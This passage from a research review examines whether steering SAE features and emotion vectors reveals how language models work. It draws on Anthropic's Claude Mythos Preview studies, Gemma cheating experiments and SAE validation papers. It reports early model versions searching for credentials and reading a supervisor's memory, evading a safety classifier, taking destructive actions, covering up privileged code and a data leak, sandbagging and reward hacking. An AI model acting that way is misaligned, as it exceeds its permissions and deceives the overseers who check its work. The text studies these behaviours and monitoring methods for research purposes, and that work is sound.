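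Steering some features related to evaluation awareness or sandbagging recovered about as much accuracy as steering features for expertise or truthfulness, and more than steering unrelated ones. But amplifying a feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered accuracy, and the researchers could not explain why. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it was deployed and not in an evaluation also recovered accuracy.

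Damage from the edit could account for some of the recovery. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, well above the sandbagging score of 15.6%. An edit that stopped the model from avoiding the right answers but left it guessing would therefore give a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/43, or about 22%. The experiment did not test a random vector at the same layer, which could have shown how much of the recovery came from such damage. The researchers caution that the features may have acted as targeted noise and that sandbagging on instruction is unlikely to resemble real sandbagging. They also doubt that the added sentence would work on a model that sandbags competently, since it might make the question look even more like a test.

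## What has steering shown about the states behind unsafe actions?

Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, both in real coding sessions and in training. Anthropic used SAE features and other steering vectors to study the model's internal state during these actions. The experiments used several early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version behaves this way much less often and less severely.

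### Two coding sessions

In one internal session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a code change with a cryptographic signature). The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the filesystem for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

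An SAE feature for security risks and data leaks fired when the model first inspected the running programs, and more strongly as it scanned their memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" peaked when the model suggested low-level tools for reading that memory. Other features, such as one that fired after each failed attempt, seemed to reflect persistence. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. The features suggest that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but they don't clearly show that it represented them as wrong.

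In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a script that would skip permission checks. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned a script that left out the forbidden setting but told the user to add it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. Descriptions from the activation verbaliser, however, presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic thinks the features and the descriptions can both be right if the features reflect that the model is getting round a check, but not whether it thinks doing so is wrong. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a script without it.

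These readouts suggest that information about risk was present, but not whether it affected what the model did.

### Cutting a transcript before the damage

To test for effects on behaviour, Anthropic studied destructive actions, meaning operations that are hard to reverse and that the user had not adequately authorised or had explicitly ruled out. Examples include deleting files that the user didn't ask to delete, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The experiment had four steps:

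1. Find real coding transcripts in which the model took a destructive action.
2. Cut each transcript just before that action.
3. Steer the model and let it write new continuations from that point.
4. Count how many continuations contain a destructive action, and how many contain a thinking block, where the model reasons before acting.

Cutting the transcripts focuses the test on moments when a destructive action is fairly likely, which makes changes in its rate easier to measure. The rates don't show how often the model would reach such a moment in ordinary use. The model's earlier choices also remain in the text, so the experiment can't reveal much about the states that led to them.

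The researchers tried a large set of vectors and found three groups with reliable effects:

| Vectors | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigorous personas | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Researchers make these vectors by contrasting the model's activations on different texts, not by using an SAE. For emotion vectors, the texts are stories whose characters feel different emotions. For persona vectors, they are texts from models prompted to adopt different personalities. The labels therefore describe texts that the researchers chose in advance.

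Anthropic found the emotion results somewhat unexpected. Its explanation is that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think, much as people in a bad mood may ruminate and feel less able to act. Anthropic had found that thinking first generally made destructive actions less likely. The explanation fits the table, where thinking and destructive actions move in opposite directions for each group. A more direct test would steer the model while either requiring or forbidding a thinking block in every continuation. If the emotion vectors work mainly by changing how often the model thinks, most of their effect should then disappear.

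General damage from steering is an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't make vectors of the same kind change behaviour in opposite directions. The size of each vector's effect is less clear, because Anthropic plots the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. If the unsteered rate were 20%, a difference of 20 points could mean rates of 30% and 10%, or 40% and 20%. In the second case, the vector would raise the rate when added but have no effect when subtracted.

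The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative emotion and rigour vectors less active, in the turns before a destructive action than in the turns before a harmless thinking block in similar transcripts. This suggests that natural variation in these activations is correlated with the behaviour, in the direction expected from the steering results. But the two sets of turns differ in whether the model was about to think as well as in whether it was about to cause damage. Comparing destructive actions with harmless actions that the model also took without thinking would separate these two factors.

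### A feature that reduces the behaviour in both directions

To test the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the researchers returned to the session in which the model searched for credentials. They steered the model along the feature's decoder vector at a range of strengths and had a language model judge whether the search continued in each resulting transcript.

Negative steering reduced the search. The model didn't consider inspecting the running programs and pursued the task by ordinary means. Positive steering also strongly reduced the search, but here the model often described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that degraded the text. Anthropic repeatedly saw this pattern, in which strongly amplifying a feature for deceptive, overeager or rule-breaking actions often suppressed the action.

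Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and a negative attitude towards it. Amplifying them slightly makes the idea more salient, and the model may act on it. With stronger amplification, the negative association triggers a guilt or refusal response that can override the action.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the search happens when the model considers it and then does not refuse:

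| Steering | Considers the search | Refuses after considering it | Carries out the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Weak positive | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Strong positive | 90% | 80% | 18% |

As steering strength increases, the feature makes the model consider the search more at every step, but the model searches more often at first and then less often. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate positive steering increased misaligned actions before refusals became the main response at higher strengths. As with the curved responses described earlier, a derivative at zero strength would miss the fall, and it can't predict a reduction under both positive and negative steering.

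The refusals are the best evidence for the dual role. If steering had only disrupted the model, we would expect confused or incomplete work more than clear statements that the task was unsafe. But Anthropic doesn't report steering with random vectors in this experiment, so we don't know how many refusals an unrelated edit of the same size would cause.

The researchers also compared the feature's direction with the emotion vectors. The ten nearest vectors were all for unpleasant, intense emotions (negative valence and high arousal). The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

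This similarity is small, since the component along "hateful" accounts for only about 1.7% of the edit's squared length (0.13² = 0.0169). The ten matches also aren't independent evidence, because the vectors for hateful, disgusted and enraged probably resemble one another. The overlap is consistent with a negative association, but it doesn't show that this component causes the refusals. Steering with the feature after removing its overlap with the emotion vectors would test that. If the refusals persisted, something else in the feature's direction would have to be causing them.

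Anthropic has used features to monitor training. It flagged transcripts when a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a reference set, then used Claude to sort them and discard uninteresting ones. This found real problems, including an episode in which the model searched for the files used to grade it. However, high activation of a feature for an unsafe action could precede either the action or a refusal, so a monitor also has to check what the model does next.

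### How training changed the features

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the bad behaviour came from post-training or was already likely in the pretrained model. They took transcripts in which the post-trained model misbehaved, cut them just before the misaligned action, and had both models continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most from the pretrained to the post-trained model, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly.

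The comparison is biased because the researchers chose moments at which the post-trained model had misbehaved. This would tend to make that model's rates look higher, so the increases are less certain than the decreases. The pretrained model also had to continue text that may already have contained subtle signs of misbehaviour, and there is no obvious standard for how it should act in a long coding session.

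When the pretrained and post-trained models read the same text, the emotion vectors had similar activations in both, but the rigour vectors were more active in the post-trained model. This fits the modest fall in destructive actions, since steering with the rigour vectors made those actions less likely. It doesn't explain the rise in overeager behaviour.

The results for SAE features were even less clear. The effect of steering a given feature often changed during post-training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between features' effects and the changes in their activation levels. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and raises some output by 1 per unit of activation, it contributes 2. If training doubles the activation to 4 but halves the effect per unit to 0.5, the contribution is still 2. Someone who looked only at activations would think the feature had become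 more important.

This is a reason to be cautious about the Sonnet 4.5 finding that features related to tests grew more active during training. Greater activity alone doesn't show that the features came to affect behaviour more. To test that, researchers need to repeat the steering at each stage of training. For Mythos Preview, a simpler method sometimes worked better. Anthropic searched the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour and found cases where training had directly reinforced something very similar.

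### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions what the emotion vectors represent. Stories about desperate characters are usually also about people running out of options, so contrasting them with other stories could give a vector for desperation, for being short of options, or for both. In this view, the model responds to features of its situation, such as how likely it is that someone is watching or whether an action can be undone. Emotion vectors would pick up these features only because people describe situations in emotional language.

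The Anthropic researchers who developed the emotion vectors partly concede the point. In a passage Peiris quotes, they say the vectors may be "partially confounded by particular details of the settings" they used to evoke each emotion. Peiris thinks this understates the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion categories will find whatever correlates with them.

The steering results give her view some support. The vectors for "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model think more and take fewer destructive actions. That would make sense if each vector moved the model towards treating its situation as one that calls for care.

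Peiris also contrasts the destructive actions with episodes in the same system card in which the model failed repeatedly at a task. The desperation vector rose during those failures and fell when the model found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. A negative emotion thus seems to precede one kind of misbehaviour and protect against another. In an episode with an impossible proof, the desperation vector fell once the model settled on a trivial approach, and the hope and satisfaction vectors rose as it presented an incorrect result. She argues that the vectors tracked the options open to the model rather than whether it succeeded.

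This part of the argument is weaker. People also feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe, and fear can make someone careful in one situation and reckless in another. Peiris replies that allowing a different emotion for each behaviour makes the emotional account hard to falsify. But one can also invent a suitable "situation" after the fact for almost any behaviour, so her own account is also hard to falsify unless the situations are specified in advance.

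She also draws on steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where amplifying desperation increased reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it properly) but the text showed no visible desperation. Steering against calm also increased reward hacking, but the text was agitated, with capitalised words and broken-off sentences. The contrast shows that a vector's effect on tone can differ from its effect on actions. It doesn't rule out an emotional representation that affects choices without affecting tone.

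### The test that Peiris proposes

The most useful cases for separating the two accounts are two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up their actions. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it put code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file. It designed the code to erase itself afterwards, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. In the other, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it accidentally ran too broad a search, which returned the answer to its task. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight".

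In the database episode, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the careless search. Features for cheating became active after the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation became active as the model chose the interval. Anthropic reports SAE features and verbalised activations for both cover-ups, but no emotion vectors.

Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in these episodes. If they stay flat while the SAE features for concealment are strongly active, then the emotion vectors don't capture the information most relevant to safety, and a monitor built on them would miss it. The configuration-file episode allows a comparison within one transcript, because the activation verbaliser described growing excitement as the model built the exploit, then switched to strategic terms as the model hid the evidence. Conversely, she suggests measuring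 SAE features in the task-failure episodes to see whether features for reward hacking become active before desperation rises.

Flat emotion vectors would be informative about monitoring but wouldn't refute the emotional account of destructive actions, since emotions could matter for one behaviour and not the other. Active ones would be less conclusive, because on her own account emotion vectors should correlate with many situations. Timing is also imperfect evidence about causes, because two signals with the same cause can rise at different times. Steering both kinds of vector at the same cut point would be a more direct test.

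Peiris also suggests computing the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for "unsafe and risky code". But a feature can have low similarity to each emotion vector and still lie within the space they span together. If 59 emotion vectors were all at right angles and a feature had a cosine of 0.13 with each, the squared cosines would add up to about 1, and the feature would lie almost entirely within that space. There were 171 emotion vectors for Sonnet 4.5, so a better measure is the share of the feature's squared length that a linear combination of them can reproduce.

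The steering results hold despite this objection, since adding the vector labelled "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely whatever the vector represents. But the objection casts doubt on the conclusion that the model acted destructively because it was in something like a relaxed state, and on any plan to make models safer by managing their emotions.

### When detection doesn't give control

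*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a small study of Gemma-2-2B, illustrates that a direction that predicts a behaviour may not help change it. The model plays a coding assistant that is threatened with shutdown and is on its last attempt at an impossible test. It can cheat by setting a variable that falsely marks its solution as verified.

Without steering, the model cheated in 26% of responses. Steering towards calm and confidence raised this to 44%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%. That resembles the Mythos Preview result. But in a scenario where the model could cheat by copying a stored answer, the unsteered rate was 46%, and the same two edits lowered it to 8% and 0% respectively. The effect of an emotion vector depended on the kind of cheating available.

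The author then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on activations from the model's responses. It was good at distinguishing cheating from honest responses within a given condition. But subtracting the probe's direction from every token's activation at layer 20 didn't reliably reduce cheating. Over three conditions, the average change in the cheating rate was zero according to one judge model and a fall of about 9 percentage points according to another, all of it from one condition.

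Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers, (s + n, n), where s indicates cheating and n is unrelated noise. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves s, so its direction is (1, −1). If later layers respond only to the sum of the two numbers, moving the activation along that direction has no effect on them, because one number falls by as much as the other rises.

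Other probes, trained on the final token of the prompt, predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the training data included every condition, but performed at chance (0.49 to 0.52) on conditions held out of training. The probes had apparently learned to identify the condition and, from that, how often the model cheated in it. A readout of test recognition or intent to deceive could fail in the same way if researchers evaluate it only on the kinds of prompt used to build it.

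The study is weak evidence of how large the steering effects are. It has one author and no peer review, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model. The two judges disagreed about cheating in 28 of 100 responses. Even with the same judge model, the cheating rate for the unsteered scenario was 26% in one experiment and 80% in another. The larger steering effects are probably real, but a change of ten percentage points could easily come from the scoring.

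Some attempts to reduce cheating failed, but steering against a vector made from stories about authorised and unauthorised agents cut it from 65% to 20% in the scenario where it worked best. The results may differ because the probe's direction is optimised for prediction, while the vector from stories is a simple difference between averages.

Ablating an SAE feature associated with cheating raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points, and so did clamping it high. The author suspects that either edit disrupts the model's deliberation. Editing the "unsafe and risky code" feature in either direction had the opposite effect, reducing the bad behaviour. Refusals helped to explain that result, but the Gemma study has nothing comparable. Ablating and clamping unrelated features by similar amounts would show whether the rise has anything to do with cheating.

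## Does a steering effect show how the model works?

Steering shows what the model does after an edit. To make a claim about mechanism, a researcher has to infer from this what the model relies on when nobody edits it.

### The case for yes

Steering has a clear advantage over recording activations. The researcher chooses the edit, so no property of the prompt can cause both the edit and the change in output. If two runs differ only in the edit, the edit caused any difference in output that isn't due to random sampling.

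A steering effect is stronger evidence of how the model works when several results agree. Suppose that adding a feature's decoder vector makes a model mention tests more often, with larger edits having larger effects, that ablating the feature makes the model mention tests less often, and that random vectors of the same length do neither. A residual stream has thousands of independent directions, so these results would be a strange coincidence if later layers did not use the direction the researcher chose. Raising and lowering the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had opposite effects, which matches part of this pattern.

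A feature may contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of an assistant's personas, notes that ablation understates a feature's role when several features carry the same behaviour. Steering adds to the feature's signal instead of removing it, so the behaviour can still appear. The study treats an effect as reliable only if it occurs both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and at temperature 1, where it samples at random.

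All this is good evidence that the direction can influence the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls it a control handle, as distinct from a variable inside the model that produces the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that each conclusion holds only under the tested conditions, so steering suggests that a feature is sufficient for the behaviour in a given context, and ablation suggests that it is necessary on a given distribution of inputs.

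### When the label names the wrong thing

Let u and v be two directions at right angles, each of length 1. Suppose v is active when a prompt looks like a test, u is active when a request looks suspicious, and the two usually occur together in the SAE's training text. The SAE learns one feature for both, with the decoder vector

d = 0.6u + 0.8v

The feature's encoder responds only to v, so only tests activate it, and researchers label it "test". But later layers use only u to compute the logit for refusing.

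Steering by 5 adds 3 units of u and 4 of v. If the refusal logit equals the amount of u, it rises by 3. A researcher who trusts the label would conclude that recognising a test makes the model refuse, although v had no effect on the logit.

The pattern described above doesn't reveal the mistake. Steering along d by 10 raises the logit by 6, and steering by −5 lowers it by 3. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, a random vector of length 5 typically changes the component along u by only about 0.1. The Jacobian also correctly predicts the effect of steering along d, because the gradient of the logit is u and its dot product with d is 0.6.

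Ablation can also agree with the steering result, even on a prompt where u plays no part. For example, suppose a harmless test prompt has activation 4v. The encoder gives the feature an activation of 5, the decoder writes 3u + 4v, and the reconstruction error is −3u. Ablating the feature while keeping the error subtracts 3u + 4v from the original activation, leaving −3u. The refusal logit falls by 3, although the original activation had no u component.

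Steering along u and v separately would show that u is responsible for the effect, since adding 5u raises the logit by 5 and adding 5v leaves it unchanged. Testing prompts that contain one without the other would also show this. Both tests require the researcher to think of u as a possible explanation. Peiris's objection to the emotion vectors has the same form, with the emotion as v and the character's situation as u.

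### Can the edit cause the behaviour, or does the behaviour depend on the feature?

Even with the right label, a large edit may set off a response that the feature never causes at its usual values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore use values copied from real prompts. They pair a target prompt, which tends to produce the behaviour, with a matched comparison prompt, which does so less often. They then run three tests:

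- **Installation** writes the target's feature value into the comparison prompt, to measure how far the feature suffices for the behaviour.
- **Removal** writes the comparison's value into the target prompt, to measure how far the behaviour depends on the feature.
- **Downstream rescue** disrupts the behaviour with an edit at an earlier point in the model, then restores only the feature's value further on, to measure how much of the lost behaviour returns.

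The first two scores are fractions of the natural difference between the prompts. If a model declines to answer 40% of target questions and 10% of comparison questions, and installation raises the 10% to 16%, the installation score is 6/30, or 0.2. The rescue score is the fraction of the earlier edit's effect that restoring the feature reverses.

Che and Li applied these tests to two published SAE features in the chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B, one associated with familiar names and one with unfamiliar names. Steering with the second feature at the published strength raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unfamiliar entities from 33% to 79%. This looks like good evidence that the model uses the feature to detect when it lacks information about an entity.

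The effect nearly disappeared at natural values. Setting the feature at the last token of the name to near the 95th percentile of its usual activations raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the value reached by the published steering, which is higher than any in unedited text, raised the share by 12 points. The published edit also changes every later token in the prompt, which probably explains some of its much larger effect.

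| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-name feature, Gemma-2-2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The known–unknown directions are differences between average activations, computed without an SAE. The grammar features help the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the nurse is". The scores come from nouns that weren't used to select the features.

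The grammar result shows that SAE features can pass all three tests. The tests can also detect effects on refusal: setting a refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points on 100 prompts. The two name features' weak results are therefore unlikely to be due to tests that can't detect anything. But those results are imprecise. Che and Li used 148 pairs of prompts, and none of the four effects differed reliably from zero, so either feature could make a modest contribution.

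Installing the Llama direction's value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it changes little. For the Gemma direction, removal has a large effect and installation a small one. Showing that an edit can cause a behaviour therefore doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the edited direction, even when the edit stays within the natural range.

### Information outside the feature

In another experiment, Che and Li compared questions that used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", with the same questions using a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual vector at that token from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known-name feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. Almost all the useful information at that token was therefore outside the feature.

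Some of the missing information may be in the reconstruction error or in other features. In the toy SAE from earlier, ablating the third feature turned (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2). The original vector extended 2 units along that feature's direction, and the ablated one still extends 1 unit. The first feature supplies 0.6 of the remaining unit and the reconstruction error supplies 0.4. Setting a feature to zero therefore removes only the contribution the SAE assigns to it, and the activation may contain more along that direction. Che and Li cite Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), who recovered suppressed behaviour by editing the residual stream while holding the targeted SAE features fixed.

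The choice of SAE also affects how important a feature looks. Suppose recognising a test adds 4 to some logit. One SAE may have a single feature for this, and ablating it lowers the logit by 4. Another may have separate features for artificial formatting and fictional scenarios, which contribute 3 and 1. A third may have no suitable feature and leave all 4 in the reconstruction error. The model is the same in each case, but a researcher would report one strong feature, two weaker ones or none. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses the evidence for SAE features, warns that many of these features may be properties of the SAE and not of the model.

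Later layers may also make up for an ablation. Suppose two features both have an activation of 3, and a later layer outputs the larger of the two values. Ablating either feature leaves the output at 3, ablating both lowers it to zero, and raising one to 10 raises it to 10. If the layer output the smaller value instead, ablating either feature would lower the output to zero, and raising only one would leave it at 3. A mismatch between steering and ablation can therefore reflect how the features combine.

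Che and Li suggest that Llama's removal score of 0.07 may be too low because later components can compensate for an ablation, as earlier studies found with attention layers and heads. They also found that ablating the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. So a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the ablated information.

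Steering can look more precise than it is if later layers compensate for errors in the edit. *MoRFI* (2026) steered SAE features to reverse a change between two versions of a model. The best edits pushed activations well past their levels in the original version, yet the steered model became much more accurate. *MoRFI* suggests that later layers may correct imprecise edits by moving different disturbed states towards similar outputs. If so, recovering the right answer doesn't show that the edit restored the original state.

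The result also depends on how a researcher writes a value into the model. Che and Li tried a second edit for the grammar features that made the SAE's readout match the requested values more closely, but the installation score fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and the rescue score from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers receive the residual vector, not the SAE's readout, so an edit that matches the requested values more closely in the readout may be less accurate for the model.

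### An audit with known features

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so they can't check an SAE against them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) avoids this problem by using a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers. The network represents 22 of the features well and drops the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight numbers and matched each of the 22 well-represented features to the decoder vector with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

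Bal then tested each match by ablating the matched SAE feature on inputs where only the known feature was present. Bal had steered on inputs without the known feature. In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired when the known feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a good SAE, this happened for 2 of 22.

The 17 cases are 77% of all 22 matches, and the paper names only one of them as passing the standard cosine threshold of 0.90, although the abstract describes all 17 as having passed. A rerun with stricter control of numerical errors gives a more useful comparison. Among matches that passed the threshold, 3 of 18 were inactive in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

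These five cases arise because the toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. Suppose A is (1, 0) and B is (−1, 0), and one SAE feature has the decoder vector (1, 0). That vector matches both perfectly if we ignore the sign. When B is present, the encoder computes a negative number and the ReLU turns it into zero, so ablation has nothing to remove, but steering the SAE feature by a negative amount still adds B.

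In all five cases, steering changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average, while ablation had no effect. Steering correctly showed that the toy network uses the direction for B. But the SAE feature's activation is not a readout of B, and a monitor built on that feature would never fire when B was present.

The best reply is that the matching step caused the problem by ignoring the sign of the cosine. It would have missed another SAE feature that pointed towards B and fired normally but had a slightly lower absolute cosine, and such a feature might exist. The rerun also covers only one training run for each SAE. Bal's test on GPT-2 small used 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. One of the seven features that passed never fired for its concept, but seven features are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

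### SAEs with random parts

If successful edits showed that an SAE had found the model's own features, an SAE with random directions should do much worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, keeping some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values or close to them. They scored each SAE with RAVEL, the test described earlier that tries to make the model place Paris in Japan.

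The table shows results averaged over three training runs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs use BatchTopK, which selects the highest activations across a batch of tokens instead of separately for each token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| Decoder vectors kept close to a random start | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen at random values | 0.430 | 0.562 |
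| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.475 | 0.641 |

The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, while the SAE with a frozen decoder scores only 0.06 above it. So the claim that random SAEs rival trained ones depends mainly on the second row.

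In that row, "close" means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the random starting vector. A vector of length 1 can meet this threshold with a component of 0.8 along its random start and another of 0.6 along a learned direction. The proxy example has the same proportions, with v as the random part and u as the useful part. An edit along such a vector can work because of u, even if v has no meaning in the model. When Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.681.

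They calculate that a random starting vector would almost certainly not have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any particular true feature. The decoder vectors in the second row are therefore probably not the model's own feature directions, yet they edit facts as well as fully trained ones. This is strong evidence against using RAVEL scores to confirm that an SAE's features are the model's own.

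The best reply is that training usually does help. Fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher on causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons across several models, layers and designs. Some of these advantages are small. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51, close to the score for making no edit. RAVEL also learns which of many features to edit together, so it doesn't test whether steering a single feature has the effect its label suggests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

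### Features that separate texts but steer poorly

*SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find an SAE feature for a given concept. Each agent searched the 131,072 features of a Gemma-2-9B-IT SAE and submitted one feature for each of 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats and tax filing. During the search, the agents could write texts and see which features fired, but they could not steer.

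The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones. It runs from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect separation). For the steering score, a language model rated how strongly the steered output expressed the concept. Tan and colleagues then subtracted the higher of two baseline ratings, one for unsteered text and one for text steered with a random vector of equal length, and put the result on a scale with a maximum of 100.

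| Feature chosen by | Activation score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent on each measure | 92.9 | 31.5 |
| Human-curated reference | 98.9 | 57.8 |

Text separation and steering are scored on different scales, so it is fairer to compare each score with that of the reference features. The best agents reached about 94% of the reference score for separating texts but only 54% for steering. Even the reference features steered only moderately well, though they separated texts almost perfectly.

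The Portuguese task shows that the measures can be only loosely related. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly but fired so weakly that many other features outranked it on Portuguese text. It still steered slightly better than the reference feature (88.8 compared with 85.0). Four other agents chose features that produced no Portuguese on any of six test prompts. Some of those features also missed Portuguese sentences or fired on English ones, so their failure to steer is less surprising.

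Some of the reference features came from public steering presets, which gave them an advantage over the agents' choices on this measure. The agents might have chosen better features if they could have tested them by steering. A feature can also steer poorly even if the model uses it, since a feature that helps the model read Portuguese might not make it write Portuguese. The benchmark is better evidence against assuming that an active feature will steer the model than against assuming that a steering effect shows how the model works.

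### What each further check supports

No single control closes all these gaps, but each can rule out a different explanation.

| Check | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length have little effect | The direction matters, and not only the size of the edit | Many other meaningful directions might work too |
| Unrelated features have little effect | The effect is specific to this feature or a few like it | The label may describe the wrong part of the vector |
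| Ablation has the opposite effect | The output is sensitive to removing the feature's contribution | The edit may push something else outside its usual range |
| The effect recurs in held-out contexts | The claim extends to prompts of the new kind | Old and new prompts may share the same confound |
| Blocking an intermediate step removes the effect | The edit works through that step | Unedited runs may mostly use another path |
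| A second method gives the same result | The finding doesn't depend on one SAE or steering vector | Both methods may use similarly biased examples |

Unrelated features are a harder control to pass than random vectors, because later layers may respond more strongly to learned directions in general. The awareness vectors in the reported GLM-5 experiment failed this control. Mechanistic Validity also recommends testing two features, each on its own behaviour and on the other's. For example, a "test awareness" feature should affect remarks about tests more than remarks about bridges, and a bridge feature should do the reverse.

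For a held-out test to be fair, researchers should fix the layer and strength before they see the new prompts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) chooses its settings on calibration data and evaluates them on 64 new prompts. Because it selects settings with a strong effect, it studies how steering works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds. Held-out prompts should also separate likely confounds, for example by including obvious tests with harmless requests and suspicious requests that don't look like tests.

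Tracing the path would expose the mistake in the proxy example. If the researcher steers with d, the effect disappears when u is held at its original value but stays intact when v is held fixed instead. The Jacobian lens experiment used the same logic, holding a concept's word directions fixed while swapping the rest of its vector. Such a test shows how the edit works, while removal and downstream rescue show whether the unedited behaviour depends on the same step.

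As a second method, a researcher could retrain the SAE from a different random initialization or build a contrast vector from new pairs of prompts. Agreement between two SAEs is stronger evidence if steering the concept has similar effects in both, even if they divide it among different features. Agreement with a contrast vector is weaker evidence if its prompts share confounds with the texts used to label the feature.

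The most direct additional tests of whether a model normally uses a feature are installing and removing it at values that occur naturally. For evaluation awareness, a researcher could copy a feature's value from an ordinary coding session into a similar honeypot, and the honeypot's value into the ordinary session. If the model normally relies on the feature to behave well in tests, the first edit should increase misbehaviour. The main difficulty is finding ordinary sessions that differ from the honeypots only in not looking like a test.
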